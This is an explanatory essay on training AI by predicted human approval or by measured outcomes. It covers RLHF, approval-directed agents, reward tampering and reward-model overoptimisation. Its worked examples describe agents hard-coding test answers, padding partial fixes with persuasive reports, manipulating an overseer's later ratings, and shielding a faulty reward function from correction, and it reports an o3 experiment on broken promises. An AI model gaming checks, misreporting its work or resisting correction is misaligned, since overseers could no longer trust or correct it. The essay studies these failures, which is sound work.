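# Scoring AI actions by predicted human reactions or by actual outcomes

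## Two ways to score an AI's actions

Developers train most advanced AI systems partly by scoring what the systems do and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score can come from a person who judges an answer or a plan, or from a program that predicts that person's judgement. It can also come from what happened afterwards, such as whether the code ran, the trade made money, or the room reached the right temperature. A system can raise its score by manipulating people's reactions if it learns from those, or by corrupting the record if it learns from recorded outcomes.

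### Rewards and what they stand for

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical score called the reward. The agent's policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

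Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to give helpful answers, because nobody can write down a reward for helpfulness in one line, as they can for a thermostat. They start with a language model that can already respond to questions. They collect people's preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts the score a human would give. Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Where a machine can check the result, as with a sum or a program, developers can use the check itself as the reward, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many models are trained with both methods. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model at length on checkable reasoning problems, then finished with a stage that mixed such problems with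 reward models for general preferences.

Reward models and tests only approximate what the developer wants. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) applies this law to coding agents, which learn during training both to satisfy the measure and to exploit any gap between it and the intention behind it. According to the paper, every available measure has a weakness. Unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user meant. AI judges capture more of the meaning, but a model that keeps improving finds ways to exploit them. Human experts capture the meaning well and are hard to fool, but they cannot review work at the scale that training needs.

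The general term for exploiting the gap is reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines it as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if the designer understood it. Reward hacking is called reward tampering when it changes the process that produces the score, for instance by editing a test or covering a sensor. Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful, is a form of reward hacking that exploits human ratings.

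### Four scores for one action

Suppose an agent in situation *s* takes action *a*, and call everything that happens as a result *o*. The overseer is the person, group or model whose judgement supplies the score. There are then four numbers that people might have in mind when they ask how good the action was:

- *A*(*s*, *a*), advance approval: the overseer's judgement of the proposed action before seeing any consequences.
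- *H*(*s*, *a*, *e*), the hindsight rating: the overseer's judgement after seeing some evidence *e* of real or simulated consequences.
- *M*(*o*), an outcome measure: a recorded signal of what happened, such as tests passed, a sensor reading or profit.
- *V*(*o*), true value: how good the result is for the people concerned, whether or not anyone observes it.

Developers care about *V*, but *V* never enters a training run. Information about *o* reaches the trainer only through an instrument or somebody's judgement, which is easy to forget when the instrument looks objective. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on long projects, gives a reward of 1 if the work passes every check and 0 otherwise. For tasks that involve speeding up code, the reward is the product of two such numbers, one for correct output and one for beating a set speed. This is about as clean as an outcome measure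 gets, but it still records only how certain functions behaved on certain inputs.

A "predicted human reaction" can be either what the present overseer thinks of a plan (*A*) or what the overseer will say after the agent has carried it out (*H*). If a plan includes hiding its own failures, the present overseer would reject it after reading the whole plan, but the later overseer never sees the failures and is pleased. A program that accurately predicts the later reaction will therefore give the plan a high score, and making the predictor more accurate doesn't help. Scoring by *A* avoids this problem, and is the idea behind what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called approval-directed agents. But the overseer then has to foresee consequences unaided, and may be working from a description that the agent wrote.

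Hindsight ratings also belong to both categories, because they are human reactions to actual outcomes. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model on users' judgements of what the agent brought about, and leaving the agent to work out how to score well. The proposal explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This is plausible for a game of Go or a meal order, but less so when the harm arrives late or the agent chooses what the user sees.

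An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable. With advance approval, that variable is the overseer's impression of the proposal. With hindsight ratings, it is the evidence *e* and anything else that shapes the overseer's later opinion. With an outcome measure, it is the measuring instrument. In all three cases, improving the real result often raises the score too, but it is not the only way to raise it, as it would be if the score were *V*.

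### How far ahead the agent looks

The choice of score leaves a separate choice open. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a sum of rewards over time,

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ near 1, an action earns credit for rewards that arrive many steps afterwards. With γ at 0, training judges each action on its immediate score alone, so that later scores do not reinforce it. This is myopic optimisation. Any of the scores that a trainer can obtain will go with any value of γ, though some combinations are more common than others. Standard RLHF for chatbots, as Lambert notes, usually has just one step: a prompt, an answer, a reward.

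A short-sighted optimiser can be trained on a far-sighted score, although people tend to assume otherwise. In Farquhar and colleagues' scheme, the optimiser looks one step ahead, while the overseer estimates how much the action improves future prospects and adds this to the immediate reward. The estimate must not depend on direct observation of what the action led to. All the planning that training rewards therefore comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from long-run trial and error.

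Short-sighted judgement can also be combined with long-term optimisation. For example, a rater might score each chatbot message only by how pleasant it was to read, while the developer optimises the total score over a month of conversation. Training would then reinforce an early message that makes the user dependent or easier to please, even if that message was itself rated poorly.

### A broken payment module

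This example, with invented numbers, compares the two scores. A company asks a coding agent to repair a payment module that charges some customers twice. The agent has three options. It can submit a real fix whose code is hard to read. It can special-case the tests by adding code that recognises their exact inputs and returns the correct answers for them, while the module still charges some customers twice. Or it can submit a partial fix with a persuasive report on how thorough the repair was. A reviewer rates the submission out of 10, and an automatic test suite passes or fails it.

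| Submission | True value | Reviewer's rating | Chance of passing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix, hard to read | +10 | 6 | 90% |
| Special-casing the tests | −5 | 2 | 100% |
| Partial fix, persuasive report | −2 | 9 | 30% |

An agent that maximises the rating submits the report, which leaves the company 12 points worse off than the real fix would have. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the expected test reward is the chance of passing. An agent that maximises this reward special-cases the tests, which leaves the company 15 points worse off. The real fix scores highest only in the true value column, which nobody involved can see.

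Both scores are useful here, since the reviewer sees through the special-casing and the tests catch most partial fixes. The real fix would score highest on the tests if the agent couldn't special-case, and highest with the reviewer if it couldn't write the persuasive report. But each score badly overrates one submission, and an agent that searches for the highest score will find that submission. The problem Goodhart's law describes can therefore get worse as agents improve, because a more capable agent has more submissions to choose from.

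Combining the two scores works with these numbers. If we add ten times the chance of passing the tests to the reviewer's rating, the real fix gets 15 and the other two submissions get 12 each. The fix scores highest with any weight on the tests between 5 and 40. But the combined score fails when a submission fools both the tests and the reviewer. If the agent special-cases the tests and also writes a report good enough to get an 8 from the reviewer, that submission beats the real fix at every weight.

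The reviewer in this example has read the code and the report but has not seen any live payments, so the rating of 9 is a form of advance approval. If the same reviewer saw a month of customer complaints, the rating should fall. The new rating would be a hindsight rating, and it would be an improvement as long as the complaints reach the reviewer and the agent does not handle them.

A real fix can fail its tests because the tests are wrong. The Qwen Team found some that required a typing error in the output. The 100% for special-casing assumes that the agent can see every test that counts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists hard-coding answers to tests among the ways current agents often cheat. In *The Verification Horizon*, an automated review found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of one model's attempts,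 though those attempts passed only 52% of the time, compared with the model's average of 60%.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the host, Geoffrey Hinton, described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". They argued that training gives an AI system an incentive to get a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and that more complex systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano had opened the series by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and people could no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports Christiano's figure as "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible.

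According to the summary of an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

The forecast is one expert's, and imperfect scores alone are not enough to support it, since a student can sit a badly designed exam and still care about the subject. Imperfect scores would be dangerous if a model came to pursue the grader's verdict as a goal in itself, and there is now some direct evidence of that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a long run of reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of each on invented documents in which the grader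 rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed the two. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to complete the work.

Among the early copies, 40% broke the promise when they had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% when they had learned that it rewards honesty. Among the late copies, the figures were 87% and 9%. The run included no safety training, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a released model would behave this way. The wider gap among the late copies suggests that reinforcement learning itself made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewards. A model like this is hard to identify from its scores, because it behaves exactly like a model that shares the developers' intentions wherever the grader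 rewards what they intended.

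## Choosing actions by an overseer's judgement

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano proposed an agent designed to seek a grader's approval. He argued that such an agent could be safer than one with its own goals, provided that the grader judges the next action rather than the future as a whole.

### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur chooses every action in the same way:

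1. List the available actions.
2. For each one, estimate the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length.
3. Take the action with the highest expected rating.

Under advance approval, Arthur picks the action *a* with the highest expected value of *A*(*s*, *a*), the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Hugh normally doesn't rate actions, so Arthur estimates the rating. Christiano prefers a few hours to a few centuries because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he lives in a simulation.

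Since the ratings are hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many agents, and the Hugh whom Arthur imagines can have assistants, powerful computers and far more time than any real decision allows. He can also judge very small steps, so in chess he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore rather than its final move. If Arthur makes billions of such choices, each based on how Hugh would rate it after hours of thought, it could play much better than Hugh does. The essay also allows Hugh "the benefit of hindsight", but that would turn advance approval into a hindsight rating, and the case for the scheme is clearer without it.

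One advantage, Christiano claims, is that nobody has to describe a good future. Hugh needs only to judge whether the next step is sensible, whereas an overseer who judged outcomes directly would need, at least in principle, to evaluate everything that follows from an action, however far in the future. Developers could start with a simple agent and an ordinary overseer and strengthen both together, with Arthur helping Hugh to oversee Arthur's successor.

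The design also avoids locking in early mistakes. An agent with the wrong goal, a faulty decision theory or badly chosen starting beliefs may never correct the mistake. Arthur keeps any part of its design only while Hugh would approve of keeping it. If Hugh would favour changing how Arthur reasons, or replacing himself with a wiser overseer, Arthur makes the change.

Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and judges proposals superficially, Christiano predicts that Arthur would behave lazily and that people would soon notice, unless Hugh had approved of actions that hid the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from the people who could fix it. This argument is convincing if Hugh's mistakes are random across the options, but less so in a case like the broken payment module, where a superficial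 reviewer gave the top rating to a partial fix with a persuasive report. Careless judgement there produced a misleading submission that would not have looked lazy.

The scheme limits Arthur's decisions to the level of the weaker party, because Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both it and Hugh. If Arthur sees that giving up its queen wins the game, but Hugh would see only a lost queen, Arthur keeps the queen. Christiano calls this a serious problem but a benign one, because developers can see that the agent is underperforming and fix it by trial and error.

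### The bridge

How Hugh rates actions matters as much as how wise he is. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose the alternative is a ten-minute detour, and Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. Crossing is best if the bridge holds, so its expected rating is 0.99, against 0.01 for the detour, and Arthur crosses. This rule rewards Arthur for being right as often as possible, however bad its mistakes are.

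Christiano gives two remedies. Hugh can give the top rating to the action that is best *ex ante*, that is, on the information Arthur has. Arthur then earns a high rating for crossing only if it knows that the bridge is safe. Alternatively, Hugh's ratings can reflect how good each result would be. Put a safe crossing at 1, a collapse at 0 and the detour at *d*. The expected rating for crossing is

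0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

so Arthur takes the detour whenever *d* is above 0.99. Ten lost minutes are much less than a hundredth as bad as a fatal fall, so an honest *d* would be very close to 1. A coarse scale cannot express this. If Hugh gives whole marks out of ten, a 9 for the detour sends Arthur across the bridge, while a 10 makes Arthur take the detour however tiny the risk.

Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies. The *ex ante* remedy requires Hugh to know what Arthur knows, and so to have some insight into its reasoning. The other requires fine judgements near the top of the scale, where a slip from 0.995 to 0.985 reverses the decision. Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes insist that Arthur consult the real Hugh, even when Arthur has predicted him correctly. Arthur will then also ask when it wrongly believes it knows the answer.

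### A wide search finds Hugh's mistakes

Christiano concedes that Hugh might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take that action.

The danger depends on how many actions Arthur compares. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one possible action in a million is harmful and would still get a higher rating from Hugh than any sound action. If Arthur draws *n* actions at random and compares them, the chance that at least one of them is of this kind is

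1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

With ten actions, the chance is about one in 100,000. With ten million, it is 99.995%, and Arthur will take the harmful action because it has the highest rating. Arthur is therefore much more likely to go wrong in this way when choosing among all possible three-page messages than when choosing between braking and steering. This can happen without Arthur ever deceiving the real Hugh, because the error is in what Hugh would say, and he may hear of the action only after it has happened.

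Christiano replies that Arthur should also choose his internal steps by approval. Predicting Hugh's ratings takes a lot of thought, and Arthur might organise that thought around a goal, running each calculation because it helps predict the ratings. With internal approval, Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. Hugh would not approve of Arthur searching for flaws in Hugh's ratings, so Arthur would not start searching. This seems to lead to an infinite regress, since working out whether Hugh would approve of a step takes further steps, which also need approval. Christiano answers that the lowest-level steps run as the programmer wrote them, as they do in an agent that pursues goals.

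*My confusions with Paul's agenda*, a critique of Christiano's research programme, illustrates internal approval with an agent that buys a plane ticket to Austin. The agent uses predicted approval to decide how much computing power to spend, which sites to search and when to stop. If it starts sending angry tweets to airlines to try to get a discount, its developers can trace the fault to a component that learned the wrong thing. But the critique argues that the agent may still be maximising a score. If the overseer disapproves of maximising, some other rule must select the actions, and until someone specifies that rule mathematically, it can't be ruled out that the rule is also a form of maximisation.

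That doubt seems justified. Hugh could reasonably approve every step that compares a few more options, but enough of those steps add up to the wide search that finds his mistakes. To prevent this, he would have to judge the overall pattern as well as each step.

Another objection in the critique is that an agent consulting a complete model of Hugh at every small step would be too slow to compete with other systems. Quick approximations would predictably miss some of the subtle or distant considerations that a person's judgement of an action often depends on. If Arthur asks permission to change how it thinks up options, Hugh may also approve a change whose effects he wrongly believes he understands. Always refusing would be safer, but it would leave Arthur less capable than its rivals.

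### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

In a 1954 experiment, rats that could press a button to stimulate their own pleasure centres became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep. Researchers call the machine equivalent wireheading, which is a form of reward tampering. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski (2018) distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading, and treats approval-directed agents as an attempt to solve the hard one.

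The easy problem concerns a utility function, a program that assigns a number to each outcome. An agent that acts to raise the number it predicts the program will output has a motive to edit the program. Demski's observation-utility agents lack this motive because they score each imagined future with the current program, and editing the program does not itself raise that score.

In the hard problem, a human takes the program's place, and the agent has a motive to manipulate that person's later rating. Advance approval is meant to remove this motive in the same way, by using the person's present judgement. Suppose Hugh would now give 0.7 to an honest report and 0.6 to a flattering one, but reading the flattering one would raise his next rating by 0.2. An agent that maximises the later rating sends the flattering report because it expects a rating of 0.8, while an agent that uses Hugh's present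 judgement sends the honest one.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the easy problem in detail under the name of current-reward-function optimisation. Write *S*ₜ for the state of the world at time *t*, and Θₜ for the settings of the reward function at that time. A standard agent choosing at time *k* maximises the sum of the later rewards

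*R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

in which every state is scored by whatever settings are then in force. The modified agent maximises the sum of

*R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ)

so the settings at the moment of choice score all later states. Changing the settings no longer raises the score directly.

The paper's running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, fix the reward per rock and per diamond. The agent can flip a setting by standing on its square. The user wants diamonds, but the function starts out rewarding rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent passes the user's square. The authors worked out the best behaviour for three designs:

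| Agent | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Scores each future state by the settings in force at that time | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, foresees changes | Uses today's settings, and expects its later actions to follow any new ones | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignores changes | Uses today's settings, and plans as if it would always follow them | Leaves the settings alone, does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

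Neither modified agent still has a motive to rewrite the function in its own favour, but the one that foresees changes will protect a faulty function from the person trying to fix it. It expects that a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks, which the current function scores as a loss. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Approval direction has an advantage here because Hugh can approve of being corrected or replaced himself, whereas a function that counts rocks has no term for the possibility that collecting rocks is the wrong goal.

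The result needs assumptions that a human overseer does not satisfy. For both modified agents, the reward function must be private, meaning that it has no direct effect on the world. If other parties can inspect the function, for instance, an agent might alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both agents also need rewards to depend on the state of the world and not on the settings. For the agent that foresees changes, the settings must also carry no information about what will happen next.

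Hugh's opinions are never private in this sense, because they determine what he pays for, what he permits and whether he switches Arthur off. So Arthur could gain from changing Hugh's mind even though Hugh's later ratings don't count. Only Hugh's present disapproval can prevent this, and he can disapprove of the manipulation only if he recognises it in the plan.

Everitt and colleagues consider two further designs that come closer to Hugh's situation. In the first, the agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about the reward function the user intends. On the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible. But the designer must specify how corrections relate to intentions, and if the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted. The agent might also interrogate the user by force, since it gains from information. The second design scores plans by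 the reward function that would have existed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. For Hugh, this would mean consulting a version of him whom the agent had never influenced, which requires a good prediction of a history that didn't happen.

Even a perfectly protected evaluator can misjudge what it sees. Demski imagines a system that learns from examples to recognise successful bridge-building and then uses that standard to control a robot. If the standard applies to camera images, the robot can meet it by playing a film of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Using the present standard doesn't prevent this, because the film already meets it. Hugh can make the same kind of mistake when he judges Arthur's plan from a misleading description. Judging by the present evaluator removes the motive to change the evaluator later, but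 not the motive to find plans that it already misjudges.

### A learned stand-in for Hugh

Demski listed two open problems for approval-directed agents: how to trust a learned model of human evaluation, and how to compete with systems that plan ahead. Steven Byrnes (2026) discusses both in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* and concludes that the parallel between the easy and hard problems is promising in theory but difficult to put into practice.

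Byrnes points out that a human can't directly inspect an AI system's plans, because the system would express them in terms of its own model of the world, which people may be unable to read, and because there would be far too many. One person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and useful work by advanced AI might involve billions or trillions of evaluations. A learned model of Hugh must therefore replace Hugh himself, and its judgements may differ from his. In the easy problem, the agent runs the program whose judgement the developers chose, but in the hard problem it runs an approximation, and its search over plans can find the approximation's errors just as it can find Hugh's own.

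The other difficulty is judging ideas that are new to the overseer. Byrnes imagines an AI system inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a made-up phrase that means nothing to anyone today. A faithful imitation of Hugh cannot judge whether this is a good idea, because Hugh has no view on it. An agent that maximises a later rating could run the experiment and show him the result, but one that needs his approval beforehand has to explain the idea first or drop it.

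Christiano's later research addressed both difficulties through iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. A person trains an AI assistant, the person and the assistant together train a more capable assistant, and the process repeats, so the overseer becomes more capable along with the agent. *My confusions with Paul's agenda* doubts that these small steps preserve good behaviour. An early assistant might learn to hide distressing news from its overseer, and every later one could inherit the habit. Byrnes instead rejects IDA because he expects that none of its algorithms would work well enough to produce very powerful AI.

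A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested rewarding the AI system for explanations that Hugh, the simulated human, understands well enough to repeat the experiments. The commenter reasoned that the system must have built its new concept out of other concepts, so it should be able to lead Hugh through them, and he should reject the plan if it can't. This would help with ideas that are merely unfamiliar. But it would also put more weight on the system's own descriptions, and rewarding the system for convincing Hugh would reward persuasive explanations as well as sound ones. Requiring that he be able to repeat the experiments is the more useful half of the suggestion, because a well-described experiment can still fail.

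### Pride in one's honesty

Byrnes finds a working example of the approval-directed mechanism in human psychology. In the example, Alex takes pride in being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. A few words of praise from Hugh would delight Alex. Alex could get them by tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is more honest than is true, and Hugh would later be impressed. But while considering the trick, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad and Alex tends to drop it.

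Here an imagined evaluator takes the role that the present human has in Demski's scheme. Byrnes attributes the effect to "Approval Reward", a hypothesised innate drive that gives people a pleasant feeling when they imagine someone they admire approving of them. That person need not be there, or even be real. Byrnes mentions Jesus and cartoon characters as possible models. Some people will act on such a self-image even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. Someone planning to collect as much future praise as possible would not behave this way.

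If Byrnes is right about the psychology, the mechanism is at least compatible with general intelligence. But Alex might still trick Hugh if other desires outweigh the discomfort, and Alex is guided by a belief about Hugh's values, which may be false. On this last point, another commenter objected that no feedback loop would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes answered that the post contains no plan for aligning AI and uses human motives as case studies, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without copying their design. That is a fair account of the post's purpose, but it doesn't answer the objection.

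Byrnes is similarly cautious in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), which reports "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work in artificial general intelligence, though without a proof that it must fail. Byrnes's follow-up, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), considers how a system would come to take pride in one trait and not another. A child may become proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the older children at school admire it, or because a love of the films has gradually become part of the child's self-image. Developers would need to steer that process so that the system takes pride in honesty. The follow-up also considers whether desires about how the future turns out might eventually override the desire to be a certain kind of person. Byrnes thinks a capable system needs both.

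The missing feedback is hard to supply without bringing back the original problem. The real Hugh could correct his stand-in by rating what the agent has done, but an agent that plans for those corrections gains a reason to influence them. On Everitt and colleagues' grid, the agent that collected diamonds avoided this incentive because it accepted the user's correction without planning for it. Farquhar and colleagues' short-sighted training is meant to keep correction and planning similarly separate in systems that learn.

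## How human reactions are predicted, and where the predictions fail

Byrnes's argument that a learned model must stand in for the human overseer already applies to chatbots. No team of raters could read every answer a chatbot writes during training, so RLHF uses a reward model in their place.

### From comparisons to a reward

Raters usually compare two answers instead of marking one, since people who agree on which is better may still disagree about whether it deserves a 6 or an 8. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a typical procedure. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks one. The reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the two numbers into the probability that the rater picks answer A over answer B:

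*P*(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

If *r*(A) is 2 and *r*(B) is 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

That difference reflects how reliably raters prefer one answer, not how much better it is. If 99% of raters prefer the answer with the tidier layout, the formula implies a gap of 4.6 between the two rewards. Suppose that in another pair, one answer recommends a dangerous drug dose, but so few raters notice that only 60% choose the safe one. The gap is then 0.4, so a policy would gain far more reward by tidying its layout than by correcting the dose.

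To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer, which would normally choose the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Each comparison adjusts the model towards the rater's choice, and choices it had predicted were less likely adjust it more. In the 73% example, a rater who picks A widens the gap between the two rewards with a strength of 0.27, while a rater who picks B narrows it with a strength of 0.73.

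Asghari and colleagues train the policy against the reward model. Each answer's reward is its predicted probability of beating the other answer, minus one half, so A would get +0.23 and B −0.23. A penalty keeps the policy close to an average of its own recent versions.

In the simplest arrangement, raters see only answers the policy wrote before this training, so the reward model has to extrapolate to everything the policy writes later. Asghari and colleagues updated the reward model as the policy changed and asked for comparisons where the reward model was uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched the simplest arrangement with 200,000. The comparisons came from a larger reward model trained on human choices, so the saving may be different with human raters.

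### Language models as judges

Developers can also skip the comparisons, describe their criteria in a prompt and ask a general language model which answer is better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges on about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with labels from human experts, the judges agreed with the people 79% to 85% of the time. But their scores on Cohen's κ, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. The formula is

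κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. Chance can't explain the whole gap between raw agreement and κ, because 85% agreement still gives a κ of 0.70 when either answer is equally likely to win (*p*ₑ = 50%). The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, so if κ includes them, much of the gap may come from judges that pick a winner where people saw none.

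The judges differed more on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, with κ ranging from 0.27 to 0.88. Repeating a question is a poor way to check a judge, because Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time but both strongly favoured answers in a particular position. Answer length had almost no effect on any judge's verdict, although earlier studies had found a strong preference for longer answers.

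People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can match them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge comparing AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The study used ten pairs of reports, so the judge's true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%.

There is less reason to trust models' predictions of human judgments in specialist work. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave model judges the same blinded comparisons as medical specialists. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but ranked the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.067 for a panel of several models. Averaging across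 models should cancel out independent mistakes, so the panel's result suggests that the models made similar mistakes.

### Simulated users

A judge predicts a verdict, but some training needs a stand-in for the whole person, who asks follow-up questions, changes the subject or loses patience. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested a basic requirement for this, which is predicting how a group of people will answer a question. They combined 20 datasets on subjects from moral dilemmas to economic choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model's score is

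*S* = 100 × [1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*)]

where *P* is the distribution of human answers, *Q* is the model's prediction and *U* gives every option an equal share. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between two distributions. If 70% of people answer yes and the model predicts 60%, its distance from the truth is 0.1, against 0.2 for an even split, so it scores 50. If it predicts 40%, it scores −50. (In practice, the denominator is an average over each dataset.)

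The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Ten models scored below zero, meaning their predictions were worse than guessing an even split. Scores rose with model size and correlated closely with general knowledge and reasoning, so current models would probably do better than those tested, which all date from 2025 or earlier.

Hu and colleagues also found a problem that may persist as models improve. Instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but worsened them where people were divided. Models also had particular trouble predicting the responses of religious and ideological groups. A simulated panel of overseers could therefore show more agreement than the real one.

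In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write messages that a judge could not tell from a particular user's own. Before this training, the model was almost as convincing as GPT-5, whose messages tended to be long and hedged, like an assistant's. When people compared a real message with one from the trained model, they picked the model's as human 57% of the time for chat messages and 50% of the time for Reddit comments.

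A perfect imitation would also get 50%, so 57% suggests that the simulated messages fit people's idea of a human slightly better than the real human's messages did. Wang and colleagues had seen a stronger version of this in early experiments, where simulators learned to exploit the judge. They then capped the reward so that a message gained nothing from seeming much more human than the real one.

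### Optimising against a fixed predictor

These figures describe predictors judging ordinary material. Training a policy against a predictor changes that material, because the policy moves towards answers the predictor scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for human labels, they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They call this pattern overoptimisation.

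They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score *R*:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β the later loss. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2, when choosing among about 150 answers, and returns to its starting level at *d* = 4, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

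Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold scores mainly to answers unlike those the predictor was fitted on. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because that holds in its data, and keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random noise in the predictor would not usually cause such a fall. If the predicted score were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, choosing answers with higher predicted scores would still raise gold scores, only more slowly.

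Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Larger policies did not overoptimise more than smaller ones. Penalising KL divergence had only the same effect as stopping training early.

The formulas left open how much optimisation a given quantity of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as

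√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. The square-root-logarithm curve fitted their experiments well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy labels. They tested it by selecting and reweighting answers, without training a policy.

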